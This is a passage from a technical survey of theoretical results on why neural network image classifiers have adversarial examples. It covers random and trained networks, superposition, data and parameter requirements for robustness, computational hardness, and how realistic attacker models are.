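*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. The input has d values, called channels, at each position. Rotating the channels in the same way at every position preserves all distances between inputs. Since the random weights of the first layer are equally likely to point in any direction, the rotated input is as likely as the original to get any given output.

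The rotations of d-dimensional space also have concentration of measure, so the argument from the sphere applies to them. If d is even and each neuron's response is an odd function, meaning that negating its input negates its output, then negating all the channels is a rotation that flips the sign of the network's output. Neither sign therefore covers more than half of the rotated inputs, and almost every rotated input is close to another whose output has the opposite sign. With 99% probability, an input has an adversarial example at a distance of at most 13/√(d − 2) times the input's length, or has an output of exactly zero. A separate theorem covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, all random and convolutional.

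The result is weaker for photographs because d is the number of channels, not pixels. A colour photograph has three channels, and even with four, the guaranteed perturbation would be several times longer than the image. The bound is more useful if the first layer processes the image in separate 16×16 blocks. Each block then counts as one position with 768 channels, and the perturbation is at most 47% of the image's length. Daniely's proof doesn't show how to find the perturbation, but Daniely and Mehalel gave a method in 2026.

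A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so changing its output doesn't create an error in the usual sense. Training starts from such a network, but Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether a trained network stays close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

### When training prefers the fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied trained two-layer ReLU networks, which have a single hidden layer. Their simplest example has d training inputs in d dimensions. Each input is √d in its own coordinate and zero in all the others, and half of the inputs are labeled +1 and half −1. Two networks with d hidden neurons label them all correctly. In both, each neuron responds to one training input and adds that input's label to the output.

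| For d = 3,072 | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the neuron for input x | 2x/d | x/d |
| Constant added to the weighted sum | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum plus constant on the neuron's own input | 1 | 1 |
| The same on any other training input | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of all squared parameters | 6,148 | 3,073 |
| Perturbation that changes a label | at least 27.7 | 2.8 is enough |

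In the fragile network, all the other neurons are exactly at the point of switching on. When the output is +1, an attacker can push all 1,536 neurons of the opposite class past that point at once. Each lowers the output by only 0.0013, but together they lower it by 2, to −1. In the robust network, small perturbations leave those neurons switched off.

Ordinary training tends towards small parameters. With the usual logistic loss, the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so training continues even after every label is correct. Earlier work had shown that if this process runs forever in infinitely small steps, the parameters approach a solution that, apart from its overall scale, satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest sum of squares that gives every training input an output of at least 1 on the correct side. This tendency makes a linear classifier more robust, because smaller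 weights with the same outputs mean a more distant boundary, but in the two-layer example it favours the fragile network.

The theorem shows that *every* network satisfying those conditions is fragile if the inputs have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, and both classes make up a fixed share of them. The attacker constructs the perturbation by adding up all the training inputs of one class, subtracting those of the other and scaling the result to a length of order √(d/m), where m is the number of training inputs. Adding or subtracting this vector changes the label of every training input. The vector depends only on the training set, so it works on all two-layer networks trained this way, whatever their width. This is a simple case of transfer between networks.

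The condition on the data is strict. If p is the largest inner product between two training inputs, the number of inputs, m, can be at most (d + 1)/(3p + 3). With 3,072 dimensions, this allows 1,024 inputs that are exactly at right angles, but only about eight random points on the sphere. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found the same effect with far more points than the condition allows. With up to d^1.5 random points, or about 31,600 for d = 1,000, a single short perturbation changed the label of every point whose output was nearly the smallest. These points made up at least 92% of the training set. Networks with 100 and with 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile. Training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which is much lower than usual.

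The robust network in this theorem works like a lookup table. Each neuron responds to one training input, and nearly all of them stay off on a new random point, so the network gives no useful prediction there. The labels in the experiments were also random, so there was nothing to learn beyond the training set. The result shows that training can produce a fragile fit to the training set even when a robust one exists, but it doesn't provide a robust network that also works on new inputs.

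### Weights that training never changes

If one pixel is black in every training image, ordinary training never adjusts the weights on that pixel. They keep their random starting values, which have no effect until an attacker brightens the pixel. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, generalised this to data that lie in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes.

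One analysis covers two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the first layer. If ℓ of the d dimensions contain no data and k of the m neurons are active on an input, the output's gradient in the empty dimensions has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)). If half the dimensions are empty and half the neurons are active, this lower bound is about 0.35, while typical inputs have length about √d.

A large gradient doesn't prove that an adversarial perturbation exists, because neurons may switch on or off as the input changes. The main theorem therefore constructs one. The attacker adds up the leftover random weights of all neurons that count towards the wrong answer and subtracts those of the neurons that count towards the right one. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so each neuron responds mainly to its own part of this sum. This makes the neurons for the wrong answer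 more active without increasing the activity of any neuron for the right answer. The same direction works for all inputs in the subspace that share a label.

The proof requires many more empty dimensions than hidden neurons. With 3,072 dimensions, half of them empty, the theorem covers networks with at most five hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the proof, and they found the effect in larger networks experimentally.

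This kind of vulnerability is simple to remedy. Starting with much smaller random weights leaves smaller weights in the empty dimensions after training. Weight decay, a common method that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, gradually removes them. If it shrinks weights by 0.01% per step, about 43,600 steps reduce the gradient in the empty dimensions to at most 0.018 for d = 3,072. Changing the network's answer through those dimensions would then take a perturbation about as long as the input.

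Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks. Their data were random points from a 28-dimensional sphere and handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, both placed in a 784-dimensional space. With smaller starting weights, attacks needed larger perturbations if they were confined to the empty dimensions or could move in any direction. But attacks within the data's own subspace were almost as easy as before, so the leftover weights were not the only source of vulnerability.

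Photographs only approximately satisfy the assumption. On CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal components account for 95% of the variance, but the images still vary a little along the others. So training does adjust the weights in those directions, and some of the faint patterns there may help predict the label.

### A network too small to be stable

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) constructs data for which any network of a fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable. In a version of the example, the inputs have first coordinates 0.667, 0.400, 0.286, 0.222 and so on, approaching zero. Their labels alternate between 0 and 1 and depend only on this coordinate. The second coordinate is 0 for inputs labeled 0 and a tiny number δ for those labeled 1.

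A small network can label every input correctly by dividing the second coordinate by δ. But an attacker can make the network give the wrong answer by changing that coordinate by only δ, which sets it to 0. Ilyas and colleagues would call the second coordinate a useful but non-robust feature.

The network could use the first coordinate instead, but it would need enough neurons to follow all the alternations. Along a straight line, a hidden layer of N ReLU neurons produces at most N + 1 linear pieces, and each further layer can multiply the number of pieces by at most its width plus one. Because the output is linear within each piece, the label changes at most once per piece. When there are far more alternations than pieces, the network must misclassify some inputs once the second coordinate is removed. A large enough network can follow the first coordinate, ignore the second and be both accurate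 and stable.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that neither adversarial training nor more data can solve the problem while the network's size stays fixed. The required size grows with the amount of data.

The theorem guarantees little for networks of practical size because it requires so much data. Let P be the product of the hidden layers' widths after adding one to each. To guarantee at least q unstable inputs, the number of training and test inputs together must be at least C·(qP)^1.5, where C is an unspecified constant. If C is 1, the theorem guarantees only nine unstable inputs out of a million for a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. With ten such layers, guaranteeing even one would require about 10⁴⁵ inputs.

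"Stable" also has a very weak meaning here. With a million training inputs, a 1% chance that the guarantee fails and C = 1, the theorem guarantees that the larger network withstands changes of up to 10⁻³². The smaller network fails under even smaller changes, but neither result concerns changes on the scale of 8/255. The construction proves that a network's size can cause instability, but it doesn't show whether size is the cause in image classifiers.

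### Superposition

A network may also represent more things than it has dimensions. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, and the activation along that direction as the strength of the feature. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from any given input, the layer can store many more than 20 by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

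For 100 directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, the squares of all the overlaps must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. Each direction's overlap with itself is 1, so these contribute 100 and leave at least 400 for the 9,900 overlaps between different features, or about 0.04 each. A typical overlap is then at least 0.2. When one feature is active at strength 1, another may seem active at 0.2, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses this weak signal.

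An attacker can defeat the threshold by changing many features at once. If each of the other 99 features changes by 0.05 in the direction that adds to the target, the combined effect is 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99. This is the linear argument again, applied to the features inside a network. How much the overlaps help the attacker depends on how the size of the change is measured. The 99 changes have a combined ℓ2 length of about 0.5. A change of that length to the target feature alone would move it by 0.5, so under an ℓ2 limit the overlaps only about double the effect. If the limit is instead 0.05 per feature, they increase it about twentyfold. In a deep network, the attacker can repeat this at every layer.

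Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a toy model that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. They controlled superposition by varying how often features were present in the data. The model stores few features when all of them are always present, and stores more, along overlapping directions, when they are rare. They trained 30 models, with the share of features present ranging from 100% to 10%, and attacked each with perturbations of 10% of the average input length. The more features a model stored per hidden unit, the more the attack degraded its reconstruction, except that vulnerability dipped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

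They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarially trained models stored fewer features per hidden unit than ordinary models trained on equally rare features. In one pair of models they compared in detail, the average overlap was twice as large in the ordinary model. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

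In these toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. The evidence that superposition affects robustness is slightly weaker, because the researchers changed superposition by changing how rare the features were in the data, which could affect robustness in other ways. They argue that rarer features should, if anything, have made the models more robust.

For real networks, they used versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they fitted sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations using only a few features from a large learned set. With the same number of active features, reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if they have less superposition. Attacks also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, the average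 rose from 126 on normal images to 351 under a multi-step attack, but it barely changed under a single-step attack.

Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other change that would make reconstruction easier. But adversarial training may also make a network ignore fine detail, so that its activations vary in fewer directions and are easier to reconstruct even if the overlaps stay the same.

Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing superposition makes a real network more robust, because no method exists for changing superposition directly in one. Adversarial training might reduce both superposition and vulnerability without either reduction causing the other. Gorton and Lewis accept that other causes may contribute to vulnerability and that they can't tell how much superposition contributes. They also suggest that superposition explains the wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues,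 because the perturbations would contain overlapping traces of features that are useful in their own right.

### How much of the image space a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues studied the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, including those that no person would put there. They sampled these inputs for a class such as "cat" by starting with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the network's probability for "cat". They kept all pixel values between 0 and 1 and stopped when the probability passed 90%. For ordinary networks, the resulting images still look like noise.

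They measured how many dimensions the samples spread over with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% standard accuracy and no robust accuracy, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For the real photographs in a class it was about 10, and a different method based on the distances between neighbouring images gave about 20. On ImageNet, the samples from a ResNet-50 spread over more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. For the image encoder CLIP, a meaningless string of letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

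Their explanation is that a region with so many dimensions passes close to every image, so an attacker can always reach it with a small change. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The coordinates of two random points in the cube differ by 1/6 on average when squared. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing reduces this difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the typical distance to the centre is √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers about R of it.

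For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the formula gives a squared distance of 509, close to the 512 between two random points. For the paper's simulation, which uses a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, it gives 11, but the paper reports about 50. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, so it underestimates the distance when the radii vary this much. In either case the distance is too large to explain ordinary attacks. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of 7.1, whereas changing every value by 8/255 gives 1.7. The model explains why distance falls as dimension rises, but not why it becomes so small in trained networks.

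Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Their class regions were also farther from random noise, at squared distances of up to about 600. In the few cases with the lowest ratios, such as 80 for "deer" in a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples looked like the animal. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

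A region can have a high dimension but almost no volume, though, as a ball of radius 0.01 does in all 3,072 dimensions. A classifier whose regions have a high dimension can also be robust. Suppose a classifier answers by whether one input value is above 0.5, and that in the data this value is always below 0.3 or above 0.7. An ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.2 never changes its answer on the data, even though each of its regions fills half the cube and has a participation ratio of about 3,071.

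The sampling method also affects the result. Noise varies equally in all directions, and a fragile network reaches 90% confidence after only a slight change to it, so the samples keep almost the same spread. A million samples of unaltered noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 measured for the ordinary network. With a robust network, the samples have to move much further from the noise, so they can become more alike. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the samples moved, and the method itself should produce some correlation between dimension, distance and robustness.

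The comparison of 18 networks is also correlational. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness without the lower dimension causing the robustness. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had a ratio of 3,016 for "frog", so a network can be considerably robust without a large reduction in every class. The claim that robustness requires regions of low dimension remains a hypothesis until someone tests it by lowering the dimension directly and then attacking the network.

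### What a different network or training method could remove

Leftover random weights are the easiest cause to remove, since weight decay and smaller starting weights both reduce them. In the construction of Bastounis and colleagues, a larger network solves the problem if training finds the solution that ignores the fragile coordinate. Size alone doesn't ensure this, because a larger network can still use that coordinate, and ordinary training doesn't penalize this.

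Widening the two-layer networks studied by Vardi and colleagues doesn't make them less vulnerable, so the training objective has to change. Their theorem covers training on unmodified inputs, so adversarial training might lead to a different network. If superposition is a major cause of vulnerability, wider layers could in principle give features more room, but a network might use that room to store more features instead of separating the ones it has. Adversarial training seems to reduce superposition, though the network can then store fewer features.

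None of these changes would make a fragile feature in the data robust, so any trade-off between robustness and accuracy that comes from the data would remain.

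## What it costs to learn a robust classifier

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Later work added that a robust classifier may need far more parameters than an ordinary one.

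### Training examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples a learner needs for standard and for robust accuracy. In the paper's model, the label y is +1 or −1, and each class has a normal distribution in d dimensions with mean yθ, where θ is an unknown vector of length about √d. Every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

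One labelled example is enough for high standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but that noise is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so it largely cancels in the weighted sum, while the small contributions from θ add up.

Suppose d = 3,072, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 4.5. The classifier built from one example is correct about 99.6% of the time. If an attacker can shift each input value by 0.5, a ninth of the noise's standard deviation, its accuracy falls to about 1%. The attacker can exploit the noise in every weight, even though that noise adds nothing to accuracy. Averaging several examples reduces the noise, and robust accuracy rises to about 50% with 4 examples and 99% with 12. A classifier that used θ itself would make almost no errors under this attack,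 so the low robust accuracy is due only to the shortage of data.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for small constant perturbation budgets ε, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to learn a robust classifier. When the noise is at its largest, no learning method can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples. √d is seven times larger for a 224×224 colour image than for a 32×32 one.

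The lower bound comes from the learner's uncertainty about the class means. After n examples, the learner has an estimate z of the mean of class +1, and −z is its estimate for class −1. Given these examples, a new input is equally likely to lie in any direction around the estimate for its class. If no coordinate of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Both classes then look like the same noise around zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attack doesn't depend on the learning method, so this is another simple case of transfer. More examples make z longer, until some of its coordinates exceed ε and the attacker can no longer cancel it completely.

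For d = 150,528, σ = 11.9 and coordinates of θ drawn from a standard normal distribution, training on one example gives 99.7% standard accuracy. With five examples and an ℓ∞ attack that can change each input coordinate by up to 1, the theorem implies that every learning method has an average robust error of at least 49%. Someone who knew θ could classify almost every input correctly under the same attack.

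The bound is an average over all possible θ, so a learner with some prior knowledge of θ might need less data. The amount needed also depends on the form of the data. If every value is exactly +1 or −1, rounding again removes the perturbation, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for robust accuracy as well. A linear classifier without rounding needs many examples. On handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly black or white, a built-in rounding step greatly reduced the number of training images needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

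Their experiments on real images also showed that robust classifiers need more data. On a set of more than 600,000 house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, they found that robust accuracy was much higher on training images than on test images, the same gap that Yang and colleagues later reported.

The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error much as the TRADES paper did. Checking whether a perturbation changes the classifier's answer needs no labels, and training on unlabelled images improved robust accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proved that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models, and *The Curious Case of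 Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that it can even lower a robust model's accuracy on unmodified inputs.

With unlimited computation, the number of examples needed would be a smaller problem. Suppose a learner has a list of 2^3,072 candidate classifiers, one of which is perfectly robust. A candidate with a robust error above 5% makes no robust errors on n random examples with probability at most 0.95^n. With about 42,000 examples, the chance that any such candidate makes no robust errors is below 1%. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and Bubeck and colleagues proved a general version of this. They conclude that a lack of data is probably not the main obstacle. But the learner in this example would have to test about 10⁹²⁵ candidates.

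In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that robust learning from a VC class, like ordinary learning, needs only a finite number of examples. A VC class is a family of classifiers with a limit on how many points it can label in every possible way. "Improperly" means that the learner may have to use a classifier outside the family, such as a vote among several of its members. A training method that searches only among networks of one design could therefore fail even with plenty of data.

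### Model size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them. Their result concerns a model with p parameters trained on n examples in d dimensions. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise that can't be predicted from the input. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input. If labels are ±1 and a random 10% of them are wrong, σ² is 0.36, and no function can have a lower mean squared error on new data. A function can have a lower error on the training set only by fitting some of the noise.

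The theorem states that, with high probability, every function in the family whose training error is at least g below σ² has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

(g/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A large Lipschitz constant means that the output changes steeply somewhere. To keep it near 1, the family needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough for an ordinary fit.

The proof can be sketched for labels chosen by coin flips.

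1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By concentration of measure, its values lie close together on most inputs. It can't equal +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and −1 on another. One of the two sets has probability at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n examples have the label that the function rarely gives. The probability that it fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
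3. For a family of N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large. It is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².
4. A family with p parameters of limited size behaves like a finite one with log N of about p, up to logarithmic factors. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

As an example, suppose a training set has 50,000 normally distributed points in 3,072 dimensions, scaled to a typical length of 1, with labels chosen by coin flip. Ignoring constant factors and logarithms, a network with 50,000 parameters that fits these labels exactly has a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. This lower bound falls to 10 with 1.5 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million.

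The constants matter a great deal at this scale. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which he did not try to optimise. For the network with 50,000 parameters, the lower bound it guarantees on the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.055. This bound is uninformative because two points with opposite labels are typically 1.41 apart, which already forces the constant to be at least 1.41.

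Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters can be enough. Their function is a lookup table that places a small bump of the right height at each training point, which takes d + 1 numbers per point. No smooth fit can be much use on new points from this distribution, because with a Lipschitz constant of 1, its output typically varies by only about 0.018 from one new point to the next. The law also covers mixtures of several such distributions, where a smooth function can take different values on different parts, for example one for cats and one for dogs.

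#### What the law leaves out

The noise assumption is essential because, without noise, a small family of functions might contain a smooth one that fits the data perfectly, as the rule based on length does for the two concentric spheres. The law also does not apply to a network that stops training once it reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping as a way around the law and cite experiments in which it helped adversarial training.

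The assumption about concentration is equally important. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) replaced it with the much weaker condition that the data are bounded. As Peter reports, the limit then becomes proportional to √(n/p), without the factor d, so it barely constrains a network with as many parameters as examples. Peter's extensions allow somewhat heavier tails, uneven mixtures, several outputs and examples that depend on one another, but all still require noisy labels.

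A high Lipschitz constant doesn't imply that most inputs have adversarial examples, because the function might be steep only in a few places. Bubeck and Sellke note that the average squared slope of a fitted function can be exponentially small. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite family of classifiers that contains no perfect one. They prove that if a classifier in the family has a training error well below the family's lowest true error, its average distance is at most about √(p/(nd)), where p is the logarithm of the family's size and is at least n. For p = n and d = 3,072, the bound is about 0.018 times a constant.

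That is also roughly the distance in the example with two hemispheres, where no classifier that splits the sphere evenly can do much better, however many parameters it has. On such data, a larger network can increase the average distance only by giving almost every input the same label and memorising the exceptions. Real images don't share this geometry, and in experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy.

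Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model, with a fixed random first layer, stays fragile at any size, while another type becomes robust at about nd parameters. The two-layer networks studied by Vardi and colleagues also stay fragile at any width.

#### Estimates for real images

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' results on networks for handwritten digits, and called the comparison highly speculative. The 60,000 training images have 784 pixels each but seem to vary in far fewer independent ways. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law's estimate of nd parameters is between about one and ten million. The networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, so the estimate is roughly right, and much closer than the 60,000 that one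 parameter per example would give.

For ImageNet, with 14 million images, they suggested that robust networks might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. The suggested range assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, but they also mention an estimate of about 40, which would give only 560 million parameters. We can't use the law to tell whether ImageNet networks are too small until we know which dimension is relevant.

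#### The conjecture for two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had earlier conjectured a similar law for two-layer networks, in which fitting n noisy labels with m neurons requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m), however large the weights are. The universal law covers only networks with weights of limited size, and Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with huge weights that violate its bound.

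*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for networks with ReLU or other piecewise linear activation functions. Each ReLU neuron bends the network's output along the flat surface where the neuron switches on. Bends along different surfaces can't cancel, and a function with Lipschitz constant L can't change slope by more than 2L. Any network of this kind with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore be rewritten with moderate weights, even if its original weights were enormous, and the counting argument applies again. The case of smooth activation functions remains open, as does removing the logarithmic factor.

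### Computing time

A learner might have enough examples and a large enough network but no fast way to find the right parameters. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task on which a broad class of algorithms provably has this problem.

The construction starts with normal noise in d dimensions and a few hidden directions chosen at random. Along those directions, the two classes follow different, well-separated distributions that share many simple averages. For example, in one dimension, suppose class A takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, while class B is 0 half the time and −√2 or √2 a quarter of the time each. The averages of x, x² and x³ are the same for both classes, but every value in one class is at least 0.41 from every value in the other. Anyone who knows the hidden direction can classify every input correctly, even after changes of up to 0.2, but the two classes look like almost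 the same noise from every other direction.

The task also includes an extra coordinate that makes ordinary learning easy. Like the second coordinate in the construction of Bastounis and colleagues, it reveals the label to a simple classifier but is easy to erase, so a robust classifier has to use the hidden directions. An accurate classifier is therefore easy to learn, but a robust one is hard to learn, even though a modest number of examples is enough to determine it.

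The proof of hardness applies to the statistical query model, in which an algorithm has no access to individual examples, only to averages over the data, such as the average of a gradient, with a small error. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, fit this model. Bubeck and colleagues proved that such an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d, even if the answers are exponentially precise. Methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, fall outside the model. The researchers believe these would also fail, but couldn't prove it.

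#### A task based on cryptography

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers every efficient algorithm by adding a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string of bits into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. In the paper's simplest task, one class contains random n-bit strings and the other contains a generator's outputs from random n/2-bit strings.

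The classes are far apart because the generator has few outputs. For n = 3,072, it can produce at most 2^1,536 of the 2^3,072 possible strings. Fewer than one random string in 10³⁵ can be turned into an output by flipping 300 bits or fewer. Almost all random strings are therefore at least 17 from every output in ℓ2 distance, so a classifier that picks the nearer class withstands changes of up to about 8.6, or 22% of a string's typical ℓ2 norm. But by the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient classifier can do better than guessing.

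In this first task, a robust classifier exists but nobody could run it. To create a task whose robust classifier can be run, the researchers used a generator with a secret key, the Blum–Blum–Shub generator. It works with remainders after division by N, the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can quickly recognise the generator's outputs, but a learner who sees only examples cannot if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. This assumption says that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell squares among the remainders from certain other numbers without knowing the factors of N. For instance, 23 is a square modulo 77 because 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. As before, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

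If the attacker can only change each bit's value by less than 0.5, rounding restores the original string, so the fast classifier that uses the key is also robust. Larger changes can flip bits, and the proof doesn't give a fast way to recognise outputs altered like this. It shows only that the classes are far apart and that a classifier with the key can quickly identify unaltered outputs.

#### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

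Many hardness results in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive constant c. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation.

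Neither hardness result for robust learning relies on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The statistical-query result bounds the number of queries and needs no unproven assumption. The cryptographic result assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the underlying problem, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are much slower than polynomial. That assumption never required exponential hardness, since the best factoring methods already took less than exponential time before 2026. A fast way to factor large numbers would break the assumption, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor them quickly. The new algorithms have no practical effect on problems of realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is the same as exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

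The results prove that computation can be the obstacle, but both tasks were designed to hide the robust solution, and nothing indicates that photographs are similar in this respect. Human vision suggests that some efficient robust classifier exists for photographs, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find one from labelled images.

### Robust accuracy as networks and datasets grow

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues described 47% as the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74%, with a standard accuracy of about 94%, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used larger networks and added many artificially generated images to the training set. Their standard accuracy was well above the 79.6% of Tsipras and colleagues' adversarially trained network, so much of that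 network's loss of accuracy came from its training rather than from the data.

Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robust accuracy depends on the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. Their fitted curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and they judged that approaching that level by scale alone would be impractical. When they showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the perturbations had changed what the image appeared to show. With perturbations of this size, part of the remaining error may come from images whose original label is no longer correct.

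## What the results imply for a fixed defender

Most of the results so far concern an attacker who starts from a random input and can move it only a short distance. Few real attackers face these limits. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that people couldn't detect, and found no compelling case. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer can design an image from scratch, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

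### Attackers with more options, or fewer

An inevitability theorem also applies to any attacker who has at least the options the theorem assumes. If changing each pixel by 0.03 defeats a classifier, an attacker who may also crop and rotate the picture can defeat it in the same way. Gilmer and colleagues use this rule to spot faulty experiments. If a defence seems to do better against a more powerful attacker, the researchers probably tested it with a poor version of that attacker's method.

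A defender's guarantee doesn't carry over to stronger attackers. A classifier that provably withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 may still fail when the image is shifted sideways by one pixel. People barely notice such a shift, but along a sharp edge between black and white it changes pixel values by 1, about 32 times the guaranteed limit.

Attackers also gain a lot if they can choose the starting picture. The best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 74%. An attacker who needs only one picture to get through and tries ten random ones will succeed about 95% of the time.

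Other attackers lack options that the theorems assume. Biggio and colleagues' attackers could only add keywords to a file, and someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't change the rest of the camera's view. Such restrictions can remove the vulnerability. In the two-hemisphere example, almost every input lies close to the equator, but an attacker who can't change the first coordinate can't cross it. A theorem about restricted attackers would need its own proof that sets expand quickly under the changes those attackers can make.

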